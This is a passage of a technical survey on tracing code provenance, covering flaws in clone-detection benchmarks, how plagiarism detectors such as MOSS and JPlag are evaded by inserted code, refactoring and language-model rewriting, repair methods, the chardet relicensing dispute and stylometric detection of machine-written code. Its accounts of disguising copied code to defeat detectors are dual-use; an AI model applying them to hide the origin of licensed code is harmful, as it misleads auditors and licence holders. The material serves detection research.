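None of the four clone types depends on the code's history. A 1993 definition that Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul quote even allows for a Type 4 clone whose author did not know the other function existed. Provenance depends on whether one piece of code was derived from another, which a clone detector does not measure.

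Suppose developers at two unconnected companies use the same prompt to ask the same model for a sensor-averaging function. They may well receive functions that differ only in a variable name. A detector would correctly report a Type 2 clone, even though neither function derives from the other. Both come from the same model and prompt, and perhaps from the same training examples. An auditor who took the match as proof of copying would wrongly accuse one of the companies.

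Before coding assistants, a long, close match was good evidence of copying because independent programmers rarely make the same series of choices. Shared mistakes and odd names were even better evidence. Both kinds of evidence are weaker when developers use the same model, because it can give them the same code, including the same mistakes and odd names. Suppose that copied functions match 95% of the time and functions by independent programmers match 0.1% of the time. A match is then 950 times as likely if someone copied. If both developers used the same model and prompt, and half of such pairs match without any copying, a match is only 1.9 times as likely if someone copied.

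People also arrive at the same code without help from a model. Zhu and colleagues collected pairs of Java solutions to the same programming-competition problems. In 140 of these pairs, the tokens were identical once names were normalised. Some may be copies or repeat submissions by one contestant, but many short problems have an obvious solution. Among 700 pairs of solutions to different problems, only three had a Levenshtein ratio of 0.6 or more. A high ratio is therefore good evidence that two programs perform the same task, but it does not establish that one came from the other.

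Code can also derive from an earlier version without resembling it. V4 derives from V0, and if V4 were rewritten five more times, the result would still derive from V0, even if nothing recognisable remained.

### How BigCloneBench was built

Kitsios and colleagues reviewed nine recent neural detectors, all with accuracy reported on BigCloneBench, a dataset of Java methods. Its creators designed it for the narrower purpose of measuring how many known clones a traditional detector finds.

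BigCloneBench covers 43 common tasks, such as copying a file or sorting an array, each with a short specification and at least one example implementation. Keyword searches for these tasks in code from 25,000 open-source projects produced 77,933 candidate methods. Human judges then marked whether each candidate performed the task. Their instructions allowed a method to also do unrelated things, so the task could be a small part of it. For 88% of the methods, only one judge made the decision.

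The creators automatically paired all the accepted methods for each task and labelled every pair a clone, without anyone judging the pairs themselves. This turned about 15,000 methods into 8.9 million clone pairs. An automatic classifier then sorted the pairs by the share of lines or tokens they had in common. Pairs with less than 50% in common went into a combined category, "Weakly Type-3/Type-4", which contains 95.3% of all the clone pairs. Researchers who wanted examples of Type 4 clones took them from this category.

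Kitsios and colleagues give an example of two methods that BigCloneBench treats as clones because both copy a file. One copies a file to a local directory. The other connects to a file server, copies a file to it and closes the connection.

Pairing also multiplies any weakness in the judgements about single methods. If the task is the main purpose of only a quarter of the accepted methods, only about one pair in sixteen consists of two such methods.

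### What a second look at the labels found

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew 406 pairs from the weakly similar category and independently judged whether both methods in each pair had the same main purpose. They disagreed on 42 pairs, which they settled by discussion, and accepted 27 pairs as clones. After weighting the tasks by their share of the category, they estimated that 93.9% of its pairs are mislabelled, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.5% to 96.2%. If every disputed pair is counted as a clone, the estimate falls to 84.4%.

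Results varied by task. For file copying, which dominates the dataset, 10 of 211 pairs were clones, and for creating zip archives, none of the 44 pairs were. Some labels were wrong even by the original, permissive standard. Both researchers found that 219 of the 779 sampled methods did not perform the task they were listed under. One method listed under "Transpose a Matrix" generates a random graph.

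They then reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and judged that the mislabelling could affect the results of 128. A high score on these pairs is therefore poor evidence that a detector recognises what code does, though only a new test with better labels could show that any particular result is wrong.

Most of these papers report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of clones that a detector finds) and precision (the share of flagged pairs that are clones). BigCloneBench has so few labelled non-clones that a program calling every pair a clone would score 0.984. A detector could also do well by comparing names. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul discuss an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2022) in which a simple linear model that used only names performed about as well as leading neural detectors on the less similar pairs. When Yu and colleagues replaced the names, the F1 scores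 of three neural detectors fell by 16% to 27%. This is a serious weakness for tracing, because renaming is one of the easiest changes to make.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul did not test BigCloneBench for Types 1 to 3, so their critique gives no reason to distrust the scores of detectors that look for exact, renamed or lightly edited copies. Their estimate also depends on requiring clones to share the same main purpose, and a looser definition would give a lower rate. An auditor searching for one copied routine inside a larger method might reasonably prefer a looser definition. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accept that someone could build a benchmark for that purpose, but the existing pair labels would need separate validation.

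### Tasks that a detector has not seen

Researchers usually split BigCloneBench at random, so a detector is trained and tested on the same 43 tasks. Most of the code an auditor examines will perform other tasks. Kitsios and colleagues therefore tested detectors on tasks absent from the training examples.

They took 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs for each of 23 BigCloneBench tasks. In one test, they trained on 22 tasks and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for every task. In the others, they trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, which pairs answers to the same question on the programming site Stack Overflow, or the reverse. The table gives F1 scores as percentages:

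| Detector | Tasks seen in training | One task left out | Tested on SemanticCloneBench | Tested on BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 | 65.7 | 63.2 |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 | 65.2 | 42.7 |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 49.8 |

The average fall of 31 percentage points understates the problem. Half of the test pairs were clones, so calling every pair a clone would give an F1 of 66.7%. In the two tests across datasets, every detector scored below this, and accuracy was between 48.7% and 52.1%, about the same as random guessing.

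Kitsios and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models, each given a clone pair and a non-clone pair as examples. F1 fell by only 3 points on average when the examples came from a different task instead of the same one. However, F1 was only 63% to 70% with same-task examples, so it had less room to fall.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul suggest that wrong labels may explain part of the fall, and there is some evidence for this. Kitsios and colleagues examined 37 file-copying pairs that a modified version of ASTNN had apparently missed, and 33 of them were not clones if both methods had to have the same main purpose. The language models also reached 95% to 99% on a different dataset, OpenJudge, which consists of correct solutions to 104 programming problems in C. But wrong labels can't explain all of the fall. When Kitsios and colleagues trained the specialised detectors on OpenJudge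 and tested them on SemanticCloneBench, without using BigCloneBench, CodeBERT scored only 27.9%, ASTNN scored 59.5%, and CodeGrid classified every pair as a clone.

### Newer results on Type 4 clones

The choice of benchmark still has a large effect on scores. Zhu and colleagues tested five language models and found that the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.943 on competition solutions from the CodeNet dataset. All five did much worse on BigCloneBench.

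In September 2026, Marchezan and colleagues presented LWVIC4Code, a detector that learns only from clone pairs. They tested it on GPTCloneBench, which contains GPT-3 rewrites of functions from SemanticCloneBench, and on Kamino, a set of Python functions reimplemented by several language models and checked with unit tests. Both are closer to a Level 4 change than BigCloneBench is. LWVIC4Code scored between 0.866 (for C) and 0.977 (for C#) on GPTCloneBench and 0.926 on Kamino.

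Like the birthmark results, these figures are upper limits, because Marchezan and colleagues chose the best similarity threshold for each language and dataset, ranging from 0.70 to 0.90, after seeing the results. They compared their detector only with small language models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. One of these, a version of DeepSeek-R1, did better than the detector on Kamino, with 0.956. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger and would probably score higher.

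GPTCloneBench also labels 19,288 pairs "false semantic" because they are Type 1 or Type 2 clones, and its creators wanted only Type 4. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul warn that these pairs need checking before being used as non-clones. A detector trained to reject them would learn to ignore the most obvious copies, which provenance tracing needs to find.

Comparing descriptions of code instead of the code itself has worked poorly so far. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) describes a test on functions in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. A language model summarised each function, and embedding models compared the summaries. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, CodeBERT labelled 93% of the clones as clones, but also every non-clone. Another embedding model rejected 84% of the non-clones but found only 31% of the clones.

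Adding evidence from execution looks more promising. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* describes FuzzTuning, which adds example inputs and outputs to a program's source code before computing the embedding. On a set of 104 programming problems, this raised CodeBERT's clone-retrieval score from 84.3 to 92.0 out of 100.

### Tracing output back to training code

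All these tests start with a pair of functions, but a supply-chain auditor first has to find the second function among millions or billions of candidates. HybridSourceTracker, a training-data search that Gurioli and colleagues proposed in May 2026, narrows down the candidates for a generated fragment in two stages.

The first stage converts the fragment into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and retrieves the 100 snippets with the closest embeddings. A graph linking nearby embeddings lets the search skip most of the collection, so query time grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. The second stage fingerprints the 100 candidates with Winnowing, an established method, and ranks them by the Jaccard coefficient between their fingerprints and the fragment's. Winnowing strips comments and whitespace, hashes every run of five characters, and keeps the smallest hash in each window of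 four consecutive hashes. For example, the hashes 17, 4, 9, 12, 6, 20 form three windows with minimums 4, 4 and 6, so the fingerprints are 4 and 6. Each window covers eight characters, so any two files that share eight consecutive characters must share a fingerprint.

Gurioli and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the true source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. They searched 100,000 snippets, with renamed variables in about half of the searches:

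| Fragment length | HybridSourceTracker | Winnowing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens (about 1.5 lines) | 0.105 | 0.204 |
| 30 tokens (about 4 lines) | 0.689 | 0.683 |
| 60 tokens (about 6.5 lines) | 0.896 | 0.842 |
| 120 tokens (about 11 lines) | 0.954 | 0.913 |

OLMoTrace, a system that searches for exact matches, scored only 0.443 on 60-token fragments with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

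The renaming was mild. Only words of more than three letters that occurred at least three times could be replaced, each with a 20% chance. In V0 only `valid` and `value` would qualify, whereas V2 changes every name the developer chose. The fragments were also cut from files in the collection, not generated by a model, so each had a true source there. The test therefore does not measure how often the system would rank a plausible but unrelated snippet first when the collection contained no source.

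The method also requires access to the training data. Gurioli and colleagues used The Stack v2, an open collection whose files carry permanent identifiers from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. A match can therefore lead to the original repository, its commits and its licence. The providers of most leading models do not disclose their training data, and the EU's AI Act requires them to publish only a summary of it.

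### What an index of generated code would need

To find out whether a model produced a function, an auditor would want to search past model output instead of training data. Only the model providers could supply most of that output, and code from models people run on their own computers would be missing. Each stored output would need the model release, date, session identifier, and an embedding or fingerprints.

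Storing fingerprints without the text would give customers some privacy, but the hashes would have to be longer than the 16 bits HybridSourceTracker keeps of each. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 values. That is enough to rank 100 candidates, but in an index of billions of functions every value would occur many times by chance.

The index would also have to separate new code from repeated code. An agent may output a whole file to change three lines, and a naive index would attribute all the surrounding human-written lines to the model. Comparing each output with the code in the request would remove most of those lines. Excluding code that a model repeats from its training data is harder and would require a search like that of Gurioli and colleagues.

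Even with a complete index, the auditor could not settle the case of the two developers with the same prompt. A common request might produce nearly the same output in hundreds of sessions, so the auditor could tell that the model produces such code but not which session, if any, this copy came from.

### False matches in a large collection

Suppose an auditor compares one function with a million unrelated ones, using a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The expected number of false matches is

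1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

If the collection also contains the true source and the detector finds it, the source is one of about 1,001 results. Repeating the search for each of the 10,000 functions in a large system would produce ten million false matches. Getting only one false match per search would require a false positive rate of one in a million. The balanced dataset that Kitsios and colleagues used has 2,300 non-clone pairs, far too few to measure a rate that low.

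Published detectors can have false positive rates much higher than 0.1%. At the rates Liang and colleagues measured, the same search would return between 166,000 and 199,000 false matches.

A second detector can shorten the list. If it wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, 1,000 false matches become 10. In practice, both detectors are likely to wrongly accept some of the same pairs, so more than 10 would remain. Speed also limits the choice of detector. Marchezan and colleagues report that language models took dozens of hours to classify about 44,000 pairs, while LWVIC4Code took less than ten minutes. At that rate, a million comparisons would take a language model more than three weeks, so it is practical only for checking a shortlist.

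Even a perfect clone detector would return every independently written function that does the same job, and for provenance these are all false matches. Searching fewer candidates therefore helps more than improving the detector. If dates, licences or a record of the projects the developers used can narrow the million functions to 500, the expected number of false matches at a false-positive rate of 0.1% falls to 0.5.

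## How plagiarism detectors are evaded and repaired

Programming instructors already search a small set of candidates. A class of 50 students produces 1,225 pairs of submissions, and a student who copied probably used a classmate's program or a solution that the instructor can also find online. Instructors compare the pairs with plagiarism detectors, which resemble clone detectors but have to cope with people who try to hide their copying. Much of the evidence on disguised source code therefore comes from classrooms. The two most widely used detectors are MOSS, a free web service from 1994, and JPlag, an open-source tool from 1996.

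### How MOSS and JPlag compare programs

Each tool first turns a program into a list of tokens that describes only its structure. A token may stand for the start of a loop, an assignment or a function call. The list leaves out names, data types, values, comments and layout. *Mossad* (Devore-McDonald and Berger, 2020) tested MOSS on 30 programs. New comments and names left the scores unchanged, and reordering the functions never brought a score below 85%.

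JPlag then looks for runs of tokens that both programs contain. It takes the longest run, marks its tokens as used, and repeats the search until no remaining run reaches a minimum length. MOSS hashes every run of k tokens and compares a sample of the hashes. It picks the sample by Winnowing, as HybridSourceTracker does. Both tools ignore short runs because these occur in many unrelated programs, as short k-grams in a birthmark do.

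The similarity score is the share of tokens that lie in matches. JPlag's average similarity uses the lengths of both programs, like the Dice index, while its maximum similarity uses only the length of the shorter one, like the Simpson index. *chardet rewrite controversy*, by Dan Blanchard, who maintains chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, reports an average similarity of 3.30% between the consecutive releases 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, but a maximum of 80.05%. Version 6.0.0 has almost nine times as many lines of automatically generated language data, so the matches probably cover most of the smaller release but only a small part of the larger one.

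### Breaking up the matches

Because the tools discard short runs, a disguise can work without changing most of the tokens, as long as it interrupts the runs often enough. Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Same Same But Different*, illustrate this with a small Java function, `printRoots`. For each whole number from 0 up to but not including `n`, it prints the square root plus one:

```java
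void printRoots(int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        double d = sqrt(i);
        d++;
        println(d);
    }
}
```

The disguised version uses a `while` loop and moves the increment of `d` into the print statement:

```java
void printRoots(int n) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        double d = sqrt(i);
        println(++d);
        i++;
    }
}
```

Both versions print the same numbers. Maisch and colleagues line up their tokens like this:

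| | Original | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| Match | method start, variable | method start, variable |
| Gap | (nothing) | variable |
| Match | loop start, variable | loop start, variable |
| Gap | assign, variable | apply |
| Match | apply, assign | apply, assign |
| Gap | apply | assign |
| Match | loop end, method end | loop end, method end |

Eight of the 11 tokens in each version match, in four runs of two tokens each, which would give a similarity of 73% if every match counted. A detector with a minimum match length of three would discard these four runs, but JPlag's search would still find the run "variable, loop start, variable", which occurs one position later in the disguised version, and report 3/11, or 27%. With a minimum of four, it would report 0%.

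### When disguise became cheaper than the assignment

Instructors could accept this weakness as long as breaking up the matches took as much skill and time as doing the assignment. Mike Joy, a co-creator of the detector Sherlock, told Devore-McDonald and Berger that students who could evade such tools could already program well.

Devore-McDonald and Berger showed in 2020 that this assumption no longer held. Their program, Mossad, inserts lines that do not affect the code's result, uses a compiler to check that the code still does the same thing, and repeats until the MOSS score falls below a chosen target. The process takes minutes, and the student does not need to understand the code.

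Mossad disguised 15 student programs in C, five from each of three short assignments. The copies had an average MOSS similarity score of 15.4%, while pairs of honestly written programs averaged 26.2%. The average for honest pairs covers only the 250 most similar pairs that MOSS lists, so a typical honest pair would score lower. Even so, the copies would have attracted little attention, because the instructors in one survey treated scores above about 30% as suspicious. In a separate poll, 65% of 128 respondents said they inspected almost no submissions by hand. Mossad could also turn one program into dozens of versions that did not resemble one another.

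Mossad accepts an insertion only if the optimised machine code stays identical, so an examiner could expose the copy by compiling both programs with the same settings and checking that they match. Other disguises change the compiled program, so the two would not match exactly.

Inserting code is a Level 2 change. Later tools automated Level 3 changes by applying refactorings at random places in a program, and language models let anyone make Level 4 changes with a typed request. Dickey (2025) notes in *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* that Biderman and Raff had shown before ChatGPT's release that students could evade MOSS with GPT-J, an early open model.

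### Three repairs

Researchers have developed three additions to JPlag that try to recover the broken matches.

Before the comparison, token sequence normalisation uses a graph much like a program dependence graph to remove tokens that do not affect the program's behaviour and put the rest in a standard order. It should, for example, remove the unused counter from V2.

Subsequence match merging runs after the comparison. When two matches are close together in both programs, it merges them and the short gap between them into one longer match, and it repeats this until no more matches can be merged. The merging does not depend on what caused the gap. The gaps in `printRoots` are one or two tokens long.

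Nocte, the newest of the three, converts each program into a code property graph, which combines the AST with information about execution order and data flow. It then applies 14 rewriting rules until none changes anything. One rule turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop. Another replaces a variable used only once with the expression it holds. Others remove empty methods or swap the branches of an `if` statement that tests a negated condition. Nocte also deletes dead code and sorts independent statements. It then gives JPlag a new token list, which is the same for both versions of `printRoots`.

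Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, compared the first two repairs on six sets of student programs. The table shows the median similarity between a disguised copy and its original for one set, Java programs that play tic-tac-toe:

| Disguise | JPlag alone | With normalisation | With merging | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 5.3% | 99.5% | 22.4% | 99.5% |
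| Refactoring | 13.9% | 13.1% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4 rewriting | 28.2% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 38.1% |

Unrelated students' programs had a median similarity of about 6% with JPlag alone and 8% with merging. Normalisation reverses insertion almost completely in this set but does nothing against the other disguises. It was less effective on two sets of C++ programs, where it raised the median similarity after insertion to only 43% and 39%. Merging helps against all the disguises, but much less than normalisation helps against insertion.

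### Nocte's test

Maisch and colleagues tested Nocte with 1,037 original student programs and 540 others, all in Java. The others were 250 copies disguised by algorithms, 240 copies rewritten by GPT-4, and 50 programs that GPT-4 wrote from the text of an assignment rather than from an existing program. For each disguise, the researchers measured separation, which is the median similarity between copies and their originals minus the median similarity between unrelated programs.

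On refactored copies, Nocte achieved a median separation of 76 to 92 percentage points, depending on the assignment. Merging achieved 23 to 39 points, and normalisation did no better than JPlag alone. However, the test suited Nocte because the refactoring tool used only operations that Nocte's rules can reverse. None of the 14 rules inlines an ordinary extracted method, so extracted methods, at least, would still help disguise a Java equivalent of V3.

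Nocte raised the scores of GPT-4's copies too little to help an instructor. Maisch and colleagues measured the effect with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that one copy's score with Nocte is higher than another copy's score without it, minus the chance that it is lower. Cliff's delta was between 0.04 and 0.09, which means the score with Nocte would be higher only 52% to 55% of the time if ties count as half. The improvement was still statistically significant for two of the three assignments.

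### Why GPT-4's weaker disguises were harder to undo

Oddly, GPT-4 rewriting was also the least effective disguise on average. For one assignment, which asked for the cheapest way to connect a network, the median JPlag similarity between a copy and its original was 60.8% after GPT-4 rewriting, 19.6% after insertion and 18.2% after refactoring.

The explanation is that GPT-4's results varied widely. Sağlam and Schmid found that on another assignment, a search through a social network, the middle half of GPT-4's copies scored between 28% and 81%. Copies near the top of that range still look so much like the original that an instructor would notice them without any repair, and their scores have little room to rise.

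Copies near the bottom are difficult for a different reason. A conventional disguising program repeats a few kinds of change. This reliably lowers the score, but anyone who knows the kinds of change can write rules to reverse them. Maisch and colleagues found that GPT-4 had restructured loops, replaced one algorithm with another and swapped hand-written code for library calls. They could extend Nocte to cover more loops, but they consider new algorithms and library calls outside its scope. A copy with a new algorithm is a Type 4 clone, as is an honest student's solution to the same task. Sağlam and Schmid warn that a detector able to match such copies could also accuse students who worked independently.

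Merging raised the scores of GPT-4's copies, but mostly where the copies were already easier to detect. Separation rose from 50 to 68 percentage points on the social-network assignment, but only from 9.9 to 10.3 on the C++ assignment where GPT-4's changes hid copying best.

GPT-4 also had limits that made it less useful for cheating. The programs it rewrote were not guaranteed to still work, and Sağlam and Schmid got no valid result for three programs of more than 300 lines, despite over 50 attempts.

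### Newer models and whole projects

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and coding agents can now rewrite much larger programs and test the result. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment with six open-source Python projects of about 900 to 10,000 lines. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Plus redesigned each project from the ground up, with the original code in their workspace. These models are much newer than GPT-4, though none was among the strongest available in late 2026.

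The 54 rewrites had a median average similarity of 12.6% to their originals, and 42 scored below 25%. Moumoula and colleagues used JPlag's default minimum for Python, 12 tokens, one more than `printRoots` contains. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own originals, so JPlag could not distinguish those 22 from unrelated code.

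The rewriting usually took about half an hour, followed by about 20 minutes of repairs. Of the 54 rewrites, 46 then passed tests that compared their output with the original's. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the originals, so some rewrites that passed may behave differently in code the tests didn't cover.

Scores could vary widely between runs of the same model with the same instructions. Three runs of Claude on one project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Some high scores occurred because the agent failed to delete old files. For every combination of project and model, at least one of the three runs scored 17.2% or less. Someone who wants a low score can run the agent a few times and publish the lowest-scoring result, and readers would have no way of knowing.

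Similarity also depends on what the agent is asked to do. When Moumoula and colleagues asked five agents to rewrite one of the projects line by line and keep its file layout, the median similarity was 64%. This figure is less certain because each agent made only one such attempt, but it suggests that JPlag still detects many lighter rewrites.

Moumoula and colleagues tested JPlag without any of the three repairs. Merging might recover some matches, but the GPT-4 results give little reason to expect a large improvement, and Nocte's rules are designed for Java.

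### Programs written by the same model

Detectors can sometimes reveal the use of a model even when nobody has copied anything. Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4 write 50 programs for each of three assignments, using only the assignment text. The median similarity between two of its programs was 20% to 33%, depending on the assignment, compared with 0% to 6% between two students' programs. GPT-4's programs also tended to be shorter, which may partly explain their higher similarity.

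An instructor can find most of GPT-4's programs without finding every similar pair. For the tic-tac-toe assignment, Sağlam and Schmid used both normalisation and merging to rank all 220,780 pairs among the student and GPT-4 programs by similarity. The 158 most similar pairs included 90% of GPT-4's programs. Nocte had a similar effect when combined with merging, giving GPT-4's programs a median similarity of 29% to one another.

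Dickey cites experiments in which ChatGPT's code was often less similar to students' programs than those programs were to one another. The two findings are compatible because a detector that compares submissions may miss one student who uses a model but can catch several who use the same one. Maisch and colleagues suggest that instructors add model-written solutions to the submissions being compared, so that even one student who uses a model might be matched.

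This resemblance may be much weaker in larger programs. In the experiment with whole projects, two rewrites of the same project had a median similarity of 8.0%, compared with 3.0% for rewrites of different projects. Three models wrote them, with instructions that encouraged redesigning the code, so the experiment doesn't show how similar two ordinary answers from one model would be.

### From a classroom to a supply chain

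Classroom results depend on conditions that seldom hold for a supply-chain auditor. Devore-McDonald and Berger assume that the instructor can obtain every program a student might copy, but an auditor may not have the original. They exclude students who pay someone to write a new program, because then no original exists to compare it with.

The students in a class also all solve the same problem, so the instructor can see how similar honest solutions are and look for pairs that stand out. The instructor needs this comparison because the normal level of similarity varies widely. Dickey describes an analysis in which MOSS flagged 93% of the submissions for some tasks of about ten lines, with no evidence of cheating. Sağlam and Schmid argue that no single threshold suits every set of programs. An auditor who compares one file with a large public collection has no equivalent group of honest solutions.

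Repairs can make false matches more common, because removing differences between programs also makes unrelated programs look more alike. For the two largest sets in Nocte's test, Cliff's delta between unrelated pairs' scores with and without Nocte was 0.23 and 0.24. A random unrelated pair scored with Nocte would therefore score higher than one scored without it about 62% of the time. In a search through millions of files, that could add many false matches.

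In a course, a person decides whether similar code was plagiarized. MOSS's creators warn that it cannot determine why two programs are similar, and Dickey recommends interviewing students and asking them to explain their code. An auditor often cannot question whoever submitted the code, and if an AI agent submitted it, the agent may explain copied code as fluently as its own. Copying is also normal in open-source software, where a licence often permits it, so a match alone does not indicate wrongdoing.

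Sağlam and Schmid ran Mossad on 20 small C++ programs from two assignments while JPlag used both normalisation and merging. The median time to disguise a program rose from 24 to 110 minutes for one assignment and from 48 to 190 minutes for the other. Mossad still reached its target of 25% similarity, but the disguised programs were typically more than four times as long as the originals. The repairs therefore discourage students, who could finish the assignment sooner and whose instructors would notice the extra length, but they would hardly discourage a company that wants to hide the origin of valuable software. Such motives do exist. Asahi Linux, a project that adapts Linux to Apple's computers, adopted a stricter licence after finding others using language models to evade its terms, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026).

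Outside the classroom, people also present low similarity scores as evidence that code was written independently. In March 2026 Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0, which Claude had written from Blanchard's specifications. The release replaced the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same licence, with the permissive MIT licence. Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet* that the library's original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected. Blanchard pointed to JPlag, which found a maximum similarity of 1.30% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0.

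But Moumoula and colleagues point out that a score that low fits both an independent program and a rewrite by an agent that had the original. Corbet notes that a translation into Lisp would score very low, even though most people would agree that it derives from the original. Blanchard's own transcripts show that Claude's subagents read old source code in three sessions. In one, they read a 567-line file in full, though only after Claude had written the new detection engine. Claude could also describe much of the old design from its training.

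None of this settles the legal question. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, who saw no basis for requiring the new release to use that licence because nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in it. Comparing the code can help test that argument, but it could not have revealed what the agent had read. That is known only because Blanchard kept the transcripts.

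## Recognising machine-written code by its style

An auditor often has neither a transcript like Blanchard's nor an earlier program to compare, but the code itself may still show habits typical of a model. Researchers have long identified human programmers by their coding habits, a method called code stylometry that, like a birthmark, needs no preparation. They now also use it to detect AI-generated code and to identify which model wrote it.

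A coding habit is evidence of who wrote the code only if other likely writers show it less often. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) gave several models 257 short Python tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 put a docstring, a description at the top of a function, in 98% of its solutions, and Grok 4 Fast did so in 17%. If these two models were the only candidates and were equally likely beforehand, a docstring would make Claude Haiku nearly six times as likely as Grok to have written the code. The docstring would not rule out a person who documents every function.

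### Habits and what removes them

Layout and comments are the easiest stylistic features to remove. A formatter standardises the layout, and a simple script can delete the comments, which most formatters keep. Comments can be distinctive. According to *Code Fingerprints*, ChatGPT commented its code less than Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen did, and more often put a comment at the end of a line of code.

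Formatters leave the names in code unchanged, but refactoring may change them. In the same comparison, Claude chose longer names and ChatGPT shorter ones. DeepSeek and Qwen were more likely than the other two models to write names like `sensor_limit`, although the Java convention is `sensorLimit`.

Preferred constructs, error handling and library choices survive both changes, and only restructuring the code removes them. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* found error handling in 31% of model-written samples and 8% of human-written ones. In two tasks that *Code Fingerprints* examines closely, Claude's code relied on chains of `if` and `elif`, while Qwen's used built-in functions such as `sum`.

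The four altered versions of the sensor function keep different parts of V0's style:

| Habits in V0 | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and comments | changed | kept | kept | changed |
| Names | kept | changed | kept | changed |
| Constructs | kept | kept, with an added counter | changed | changed |

If the model that wrote V0 tended to use explicit loops, a detector could rely on that pattern in V1 and V2 but not in V3. V4 has a docstring and an exception handler that V0 lacked, so it has the style of the model that rewrote it. A detector could correctly classify V4 as machine-written but attribute it to that model instead of the one that wrote V0.

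The function is also too short and ordinary to reveal much in any version. The classifier in *Code Fingerprints* did worse on easy problems than on hard ones in most categories. In mathematics and logic, its F1 was 85% on easy problems and 90% on hard ones, perhaps because easy problems have a standard solution that every model writes.

### Detection without training examples

Some detectors measure how predictable the code is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and text that a model wrote tends to consist of tokens that the model considers likely. Oedingen, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Code Detection*, describe a well-known detector of this kind, DetectGPT. It makes many small changes to a text x and compares the probability p of the original with that of the altered versions x′:

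score = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

Small changes usually make a model's own text less probable, which gives it a high DetectGPT score. A person's text usually scores lower because the changes can make it either more or less probable. On ordinary prose, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99.

On code, its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60. Code has low entropy, which means the next token is often nearly certain whoever is writing. For example, Python requires a colon after `for value in readings`. Such tokens don't help identify the writer, so the evidence comes from the few places where the writer had a choice. Random changes also tend to break code, which makes a person's code less probable too.

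A version for code, DetectGPT4Code, uses a model trained on code to make the changes and analyses only the last part of each sample. It estimates probabilities with small public models because many commercial models' probabilities are unavailable. Its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.80 on 267 Python and Java snippets. Oedingen and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

Another method is to have a model rewrite the suspect code and measure how much changes. *Code Fingerprints* credits Ye and colleagues (2025) with observing that models change the style of machine-written code only slightly. Given V0, a model might return almost the same function, which the detector would treat as a sign that a machine wrote it. But code written by a person in the same plain style could produce the same result.

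Asking a model whether it wrote a piece of code is an unreliable way to find out. Barkhordar and Thapa tested this with five models on code from three benchmarks. They averaged each model's accuracy on its own code and its accuracy on other models' code. The averages were between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 never identified any code as its own.

Models can also be wrong about one another's style. When GPT-5.3-Codex was shown one solution by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had to pick the one by Opus, it was right only 7.8% of the time. It mostly chose the solution with a docstring, but Opus had written docstrings for only 7 of the 257 tasks.

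### What formatting and renaming leave behind

Most detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Simple ones use features such as line lengths or token counts, while others adapt a neural network already trained on large amounts of code.

Oedingen and colleagues measured how much evidence a formatter removes. They collected about 31,000 working Python solutions to programming problems, half by GPT-3.5 and half by people, and tested their detectors only on problems absent from the training examples. They then ran the formatter Black on all the code and trained the detectors again. The table shows the best accuracy for each type of input:

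| Input | Original code | After Black |
|---|---|---|
| Seven features, mostly of layout | 88.5% | 80.5% |
| Token frequencies | 98.3% | 94.0% |

The layout features still worked after formatting partly because several of them are totals, such as the number of spaces in the file, which also reflect the file's length. The token-based detector made many more errors after formatting, although its accuracy fell only modestly. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of human solutions before formatting and 6% afterwards.

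The detectors were trained on formatted code, so the experiment shows how much evidence of machine authorship remains after Black reformats the code. A detector trained only on unformatted code might do worse. The study also covered only GPT-3.5, an old model.

Barkhordar and Thapa removed much more. Their program deleted comments, docstrings and type hints, replaced local names with numbered placeholders and standardised the layout. It kept library calls and the structure of the code, and did not change the test results. They trained a simple classifier on each version to identify which of five models wrote a solution. Its accuracy fell from 73.4% to 40.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. For some pairs of models, 26% to 33% of the solutions became identical, so no classifier could tell those solutions apart.

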